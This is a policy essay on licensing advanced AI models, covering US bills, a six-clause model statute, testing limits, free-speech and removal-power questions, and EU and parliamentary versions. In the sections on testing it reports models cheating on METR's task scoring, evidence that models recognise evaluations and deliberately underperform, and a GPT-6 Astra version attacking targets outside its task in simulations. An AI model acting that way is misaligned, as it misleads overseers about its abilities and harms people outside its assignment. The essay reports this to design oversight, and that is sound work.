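The oldest of these proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closest to requiring permission for release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release and hand over code and training data on request. A developer that refused could not lawfully release its model. But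 the bill does not set a score that models must reach, so a company might cooperate fully, get alarming results and still be free to release the model.

| Law or proposal | Who assesses the risk | Who can block a release | On what test | Must release wait for an assessment? | What the legislature keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developer; the Commission can run its own tests | European Commission | Restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | Not for one by the Commission | Parliament can block changes to the threshold |
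| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developer, plus a licensed assessor for the largest companies | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Only for the developer's own | Copies of orders and regular reports |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Disputed | Federal government | Model judged unsafe | Not settled | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft | Developer and registered outside evaluators | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk above a set level of harm | No sign of an outside approval step | No special role reported |
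| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | The law itself bars release | Developer has not taken part in testing | Yes, but the model need not pass | A vote on any new definition of the models covered |

Two other proposals are both called the SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of one in November. Senator Mark Warner proposed the other in July. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Warner's proposal as a process for testing and verifying models, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

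The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks. Congress could meet this condition itself by creating the agency, whereas Californians have had to wait for the federal government to solve the problem of nuclear waste. But the pause might then end before the new agency had assessed any models.

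### What the sponsors want

Many of these proposals would override at least some state AI laws, which is what much of the industry wants most. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that a single national standard would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that most of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster use of AI, and that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Democrats have generally resisted such overrides.

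Obernolte studied AI at university, made a fortune from video games and has Trump's endorsement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). He thinks frontier AI is dangerous, but his party dislikes regulating business, so a national law with limited powers suits him. Trahan needed his support while Republicans ran the House, and will need it less in January.

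The senators' committees also have an interest in which department gets the power. Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department, so it would have more to oversee under a bill that gives the power to Commerce. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department. Hawley says the technology's risks are growing unchecked, and Blumenthal accuses AI companies of rushing unsafe products to market.

Anthropic's draft bill would regulate Anthropic itself, among other companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* mentions that the company has prepared a prospectus for selling shares to the public. The draft would forbid every other federal agency from suspending a model, a clause Anthropic has an obvious reason to want after the June suspension. The company says the draft follows a policy framework it published that same month, and the clause would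 protect its competitors equally.

Under a similar clause in the FRONTIER Act, nobody in the federal government, not even the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the Secretary's emergency orders. But an administration could avoid this limit by giving another reason, such as keeping the model away from a foreign rival. It could then still use export controls, with as little outside review as in June.

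### The bills in the new Congress

None of these bills has become law. Those already introduced expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues.

These majorities are large enough to pass a bill in the House, so Trahan can write a stronger bill without Obernolte and probably get it through that chamber, but she would need votes from his fellow Republicans to enact it. Democrats would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". If he vetoed the bill, an override would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

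Democrats can investigate without Trump's agreement. Their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, and Democrats have signalled they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. House Democrats are already investigating how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick handled exports of AI chips. The FRONTIER Act would let his office decide which models are too dangerous to release.

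## How could these tools bind a licensing authority for advanced AI?

A legislature could forbid developers to train, use or release an advanced AI model until a licensing authority has published a completed assessment of it, and keep for itself the power to make exceptions. Researchers have worked out much of the licensing process. Assessing a model is harder, because tests for dangerous capabilities are so unreliable that a regulator could run all of them and still not know whether the model is safe.

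### What researchers have proposed

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) offers the most detailed design, adapted from the way American regulators approve aircraft. A developer would tell a new federal agency how much computing power it plans to use to train a model. Above 10²⁶ operations, it would need the agency's permission. In its application, the developer would describe the model and its security, and predict the model's scores at several points during training. The agency could pause training if the model proved much more capable than predicted.

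During training, the agency and the developer agree on a list of safety requirements and a test for each. The developer then runs the tests, and the agency repeats a sample of them with full access to the model. If the results satisfy the agency, it specifies in writing how the developer may deploy the model.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes introducing a similar system gradually. Governments would first require notice of large training runs, then a risk assessment, and eventually approval before both training and release. Markus Anderljung and colleagues had earlier suggested requiring a licence for wide deployment and potentially for development (quoted in AI Now Institute, *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*).

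In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) are more doubtful. Carpenter also built the models of drug approval discussed earlier. He and Ezell point out that drug regulators deal with an identifiable product and known firms, and can see when a firm runs a trial. These regulators also know to look for harms such as liver damage, and can count cases among thousands of patients. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Carpenter and Ezell think these conditions could develop over time, as they did for medicines. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to remove products already on sale, and required approval only decades later.

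### A law in six clauses

These proposals deal mainly with the regulator's power over developers. The example law below adds limits on the regulator itself. The law and its numbers are invented, but the last column gives the source of each idea.

| Clause | Text | Model for the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | "No developer shall train a covered model, use it internally or release it without the Authority's licence for that stage." | Salvador's approval stages |
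| 2. Assessment | "The Authority shall issue no licence until it publishes an assessment that reports every scheduled test for that stage, covers every foreseeable use and carries the chief scientist's signature. A licence issued earlier has no effect." | Salvador's list of requirements; American chemicals law |
| 3. Default | "The Authority shall publish its assessment within 90 days of a full application and decide within 20 days after that. Until it decides, the model remains unlicensed." | American drug law since 1962, with a separate deadline for the assessment |
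| 4. Notice | "If the Authority overrules the chief scientist, the scientist shall send the legislature a written objection, which nobody else may edit. The licence takes effect 30 days later." | Report-and-wait laws; the American tax advocate's reports |
| 5. Money | "Applicants shall pay for the assessment in advance. The Authority shall start no review that would leave it with fewer than ten assessors per open application." | Drug fees and statutory hammers |
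| 6. Vote | "If a required test is missing or inconclusive, a licence for general release takes effect only after the legislature approves it in a recorded vote naming the model." | Britain's vote on mitochondrial donation |

If a completed assessment shows a serious risk, the Authority can still license the model, perhaps over the chief scientist's objection. The decision goes to the legislature only if a test is missing or inconclusive.

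### Training, internal use and release

The law has to define a covered model differently before and after training. Before training, nobody knows what a model will be able to do, so the best available measure is the computing power the developer plans to use. Afterwards, the Authority can also use test scores.

A fixed computing threshold would soon miss dangerous models. Salvador notes that Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion had outperformed it. The Authority should therefore be able to lower the threshold. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would not allow this.

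*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) reports that developers often use a model internally before they release it, and that their staff get the most capable versions. Tools that a company never intends to sell remain largely outside formal regulation, even in the EU. But a thief could copy such a model, or it could do harm while the developer's own staff are using it. Clause 1 therefore covers internal use. Developers have to run a model to test it, so the clause's one exception lets them run an unlicensed model on isolated computers, for assessment only.

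This part of the law would be the hardest to enforce. Salvador considers secret training a fairly minor problem, because a large training run needs one of a few huge data centres, but he considers secret use of a finished model a serious one. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators learned the truth in 2015 when an employee defied his supervisors and told them. An AI law would need to protect employees who do the same, and perhaps pay them.

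Fines may not deter rich technology companies. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) observes that large technology firms budget for fines every year, whereas drug companies obey because they cannot sell without approval. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug company also expects to need the regulator's approval for its next product. The AI law could use the same incentive by barring a developer that hid internal use from applying for a new licence until a year has passed.

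### What the assessors would do

Aircraft rules show how precise a safety requirement can be. A two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the take-off surface, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Salvador wants AI requirements to be as specific as possible, but thinks that both writing a comprehensive list and proving that a model meets it need much more research.

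The schedule of tests should at least specify how much access the testers get. Mehta proposes weighting each hour of testing by the testers' access: 1.0 if they can examine the whole model and 0.2 if they can only send it questions as a customer would. On this scale, 2,000 hours of testing with customer access would count as 400 hours, so they would carry less weight than 500 hours with full access. Mehta also gives less weight to testers who depend on the developer. He presents the access weights as illustrations, so a legislature should not write them into law, but it could require full access for every test in the schedule.

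The Authority should not be able to license a model on a promise to finish the tests later, because a company has much less reason to hurry once its product is on sale. By 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study drugs the FDA approved in 2008, according to research cited by Carpenter and Ezell.

Finding assessors is a bigger problem than paying them. If the Authority received 12 evenly spaced applications a year, and each occupied ten assessors for four months, it would need 40 assessors. At $400,000 each per year, including overheads, they would cost $16 million a year, or about $1.3 million per application. Salvador cites a forecast that a single training run would cost $1 billion by 2027. A fee covering the assessors would add about 0.13 percent to that, and the computing needed for the tests would add more.

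Under clause 5, an Authority that lost five of its 40 assessors could review only three applications at once instead of four. The fourth developer would have to wait, which would give it a reason to support better pay for assessors. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, so 40 assessors is not excessive. But many of the people who can test advanced AI already work for the companies that build it, and those companies can pay more.

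### GPT-6 Astra under the law

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "critical" capability in cyberattacks, the highest level in the company's own safety framework. On 1 September it said Astra had reached that level, and on 3 September it began releasing the model to selected organisations. On 28 September The Next Web reported on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. An early version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

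Suppose OpenAI had applied for a release licence on 7 August and the Authority had used all its time. It would have published its assessment on 5 November and decided on 25 November, 83 days after the actual release. If it had overruled the chief scientist, the licence would have taken effect on 25 December. The limited release to selected organisations would also have had to wait, unless the law made an exception for supervised testers.

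An earlier application would have shortened the delay. If Astra had been ready for testing by 16 May, the Authority could have used its full 110 days and still decided by 3 September. The law would probably have had more effect on OpenAI's own use of Astra, because the company must have been running the model before 7 August to suspect what it could do. Under clause 1, it could have run the model only in isolation until it had a licence for internal use.

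These dates don't show that OpenAI released Astra too early. The British institute may have finished its tests and told OpenAI the results well before 28 September. It tested a version without the cyber safeguards, while the public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. The simulated attacks harmed nobody. An Authority that saw the results in August might have decided that the safeguards were good enough.

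The timeline also depends on what OpenAI chose to announce. If saying "we cannot rule it out" had triggered months of review, the company would have had a reason to keep quiet. A licensing law should therefore require developers to hand over their test results, whatever they think the results mean.

### When a finished test settles nothing

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. If the law had set a limit of 40 hours, the scoring method would have determined whether the model was within it.

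The law has to say in advance what happens when a test does not settle whether a model is within the limit. An additional clause might read: "The Authority shall publish its scoring rules before a test begins. A model passes only if the whole range of reasonable estimates lies within the limit. If the range crosses the limit, the Authority may run one further test within 60 days, and may meanwhile license supervised use by named testers. If the range still crosses the limit after the second test, the result is inconclusive."

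Publishing the scoring rules in advance stops both sides from choosing the interpretation they prefer. The Authority should still report cheating separately. A model that cheats may be less skilled than its score suggests, but for some purposes the cheating is more worrying than the inflated score.

Limiting repeat tests matters because a dangerous model can pass by luck. A model with a 20 percent chance of passing any one test has about a 67 percent chance of passing at least once if the developer may try five times (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). The Authority should count every run, including those the developer did before applying.

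Low scores are especially suspect because, according to evidence Mehta cites, advanced models can recognise some evaluations and deliberately underperform. High scores are more reliable, since a model cannot easily fake a skill it lacks, though it may cheat or have seen the answers in training. Before accepting a low score, testers should try to bring out the model's full ability, for example by training it further on the task.

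This rule will hold back some safe models. While tests are as imprecise as METR's, it might hold back most of the advanced ones, and the legislature would then face far more votes under clause 6 than it could handle. Under Mehta's more flexible approach, developers must put stronger safeguards on less-tested models, such as isolating them from networks or releasing them more slowly. The Authority could make these safeguards a condition of supervised access while researchers improved the tests. But they work only while the developer controls the model. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can remove the safeguards.

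Some dangers will not be on the schedule. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Aircraft regulators partly solve this problem by adding special conditions for unusual designs. The Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft, had 32. The AI Authority should be able to add a test during a review, with more time to complete it, if it publishes its reasons.

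### When is an updated model a new one?

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but developers keep changing AI models. Training a model further, giving it new tools or building software that lets it work for longer without help can all make it more dangerous. If every change needed a new licence, developers would put off fixing safety problems, but if no change did, a developer could get a licence for a weak model and then make it more capable.

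Salvador would let developers fix safety problems in a licensed model while it stays in use, as long as they notify the regulator and, for significant changes, repeat a sample of the tests. The law could adopt this rule for fixes and require a new licence before a developer adds powerful tools, removes a safeguard or publishes the weights. A model whose weights are public needs particularly thorough testing, because users can retrain it and nobody can recall it.

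The Authority should compare each update with the last version it fully assessed. Suppose the law requires a new assessment if a model's score on a dangerous task rises by more than 5 percent. A developer that compared each update only with the previous one could raise the score by 4 percent ten times in a row, for a total increase of 48 percent (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48), without ever needing a new assessment.

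### Lost benefits and foreign rivals

Delaying a model with dangerous skills also delays its benefits. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers, but it can also help defenders repair those weaknesses first. If a model would bring its users $10 billion of benefits a year, an 83-day delay would cost them about $2.3 billion. If the danger were a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the delay would have to reduce its probability by at least 0.23 percentage points to be worthwhile.

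Nobody can yet estimate that reduction with confidence. Carpenter and Ezell warn that regulators should not adopt the most restrictive rule merely because someone can imagine the end of the world. This is a good reason to keep the deadlines short and to license supervised use early, particularly by people who defend computer networks, but it is a weaker argument against testing, since without tests the Authority would know even less about the danger.

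Some developers might move abroad to avoid the licences for training and internal use. They would still need a licence for release, which can cover any model offered in the country, wherever it was trained. Belfield suggests giving advanced chips only to developers and countries that accept oversight. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of nuclear equipment that exporting countries control. But restricting chips works only as long as advanced models need huge numbers of them, and the comparison between Gopher and its much smaller successor shows how quickly developers can learn to build models more efficiently.

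Drug regulation gives some reason for optimism. European countries once had laxer rules than the United States, and Carpenter and Ezell report that European rules moved towards the American standard rather than the reverse. The comparison is limited, because a bad drug mostly harms people in the country that approved it, whereas people anywhere could misuse an AI model from a lightly regulated country. Salvador also considers the possible loss of America's lead in AI a serious unsolved problem with licensing.

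### Large firms, legislators and secrets

Licensing could protect the largest AI companies from competition, since they can most easily afford lawyers and safety teams. Salvador considers this a fairly minor problem because the computing threshold would exempt most small firms. The Authority's dependence on a few applicants is more worrying. If four companies submit nearly all the applications and are the assessors' most likely future employers, assessors may hesitate to offend them. The law could make assessors wait two years before joining a company whose model they reviewed, and set the same fee whether the Authority grants or refuses a licence.

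Under clause 6, legislators vote on whether to accept a risk that assessors could not resolve, which is a political question. They do not have to judge whether a model can design a virus, which they are not able to do. A company with factories or data centres in many districts could still win such a vote for reasons unrelated to safety. Voters could at least see who had accepted the risk, because the model must be named and each member's vote recorded.

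The US government's treatment of AI models in 2026 shows why it should publish its standards. After it restricted Anthropic's models and reportedly asked OpenAI to delay one of its own, the Cato Institute argued that the United States had perhaps acquired an "FDA for AI" in practice without formally creating one. Cato also complained that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Clause 2 would answer part of this complaint, because developers would know which tests a model had to undergo.

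But the Authority cannot publish everything, because developers could train their models to answer the exact test questions, and a detailed report on a successful attack could help criminals repeat it. It could publish the limits, the scoring rules and each result, but give the questions and the dangerous details only to cleared legislators and their technical advisers. Salvador suggests that the regulator also keep some tests private and not tell the developer which experiments it will repeat.

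### Could a licence violate free speech?

In the United States, a developer might argue that requiring a licence to release a model amounts to requiring a licence to speak. Mark and Scher discuss the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and objected to needing a government licence to publish it. A federal trial court agreed that his code was speech. Mark and Scher report that the appeal judges did not extend this protection to object code, which instructs a machine rather than a reader. The case never produced a binding precedent.

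Mark and Scher conclude that the Constitution probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. A licensing law is therefore legally safer if it covers the release of weights and access to the model rather than research papers. To keep a paper secret, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Even if courts treated a model as speech, Mark and Scher expect them to allow a licensing system with proper safeguards.

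Those safeguards could conflict with refusal by default. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship system partly because it did not guarantee a quick decision by a judge. If the same rule applied to AI, the Authority could not leave a model banned just by missing its deadline. The law could require late applications to go to a judge, who would decide within days whether the ban should continue while the assessors finished. The law should also state that a developer has no right to release a model before receiving a licence, because Mark and Scher advise legislators to specify when any such right begins.

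Mark and Scher worry more about speed. American agencies often take years to change their rules, and a list of AI tests could be useless by then. Congress could let the Authority update the list after 30 days of public comment, but this would also make it easier for a hurried administration to remove a test. A sensible compromise would let the Authority add tests quickly but require a slower procedure to remove them.

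### A regulator the president can dismiss

Congress used to protect some regulators by letting the president dismiss them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress probably can no longer give that protection to members of any commission that exercises executive power. Licensing AI models would almost certainly count as executive power.

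On the same day, the Court ruled for a governor Trump had tried to dismiss from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Court upheld the governors' protection from dismissal because of the bank's distinct history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling more narrowly, saying the Court found that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. A new AI authority could not claim the Federal Reserve's history.

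Congress can still control how the Authority makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or requiring more than a simple majority to act. Suppose the Authority has five members, the president's party may hold at most three seats, and every licence needs four votes. At least one member from outside the president's party must then vote for each licence. If the president dismisses the two members from outside the party, the remaining three cannot license anything until the Senate confirms a replacement.

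This protection works because a model stays unlicensed unless the Authority approves it. A president who wanted faster approvals would gain nothing by emptying the Authority, since that would leave every waiting model unlicensed. If silence meant approval, dismissing two members would release every waiting model. The rule would not stop a president from blocking a company's model by removing members, and a court could not appoint replacements. Congress would have to decide whether it feared reckless approvals more than political refusals.

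It is also uncertain whether the president could directly dismiss the chief scientist, because the Court left open whether the president has that power over officials whom an agency's leaders appoint. Congress could reduce the danger by letting any assessor who worked on an application attach a dissent and send it to the legislature under clause 4. A president could still dismiss all the assessors, but it would be hard to do so without attracting attention. A licence issued without the required assessment would also still be void, whoever ran the Authority, if someone had the right to challenge it in court.

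### Parliamentary governments and the European Union

The same six clauses would work differently elsewhere.

| | United States | Parliamentary system | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the licence | A commission whose members the president can probably dismiss | A regulator whose members the law can protect | The Commission, after an agency's assessment |
| How to approve a model without a conclusive assessment | A joint resolution of both chambers, signed by the president | A resolution of parliament | A delegated act covering a class of models |
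| Who can block that approval | Either chamber | A majority in parliament | Parliament or the Council |
| Main weakness | Dismissal of regulators | The government's own majority | Parliament cannot block an ordinary licence |

A parliament such as Britain's could make clause 6 a simple vote, as Britain's did for mitochondrial donation, and forbid ministers to dismiss the regulator without cause. But since the government normally has a majority, the notice in clause 4 matters more there than the vote. The chief scientist's objection should go to a committee chaired by an opposition member, with time to question the scientist in public before the licence takes effect. If the government depends on smaller parties, those parties could make careful licensing a condition of their support, as Norway's Socialist Left did with seabed mining.

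In the EU, the Commission would probably issue each licence as an implementing act, which Parliament cannot block, so clause 6 would need a different form. The law could forbid the Commission from licensing any model without a conclusive assessment, and allow exceptions only for whole classes of models, such as those that only hospitals may use. Each exception would require a delegated act, which Parliament can block.

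If the Commission issued a licence without the required assessment, Parliament could ask the Court of Justice to annul it. In the chromium case, annulment took more than two years, which is far too long to leave an AI model on sale. The EU law should therefore include the last sentence of clause 2, so that a national court could treat the licence as void sooner, or at least ask the Court of Justice for an urgent ruling.
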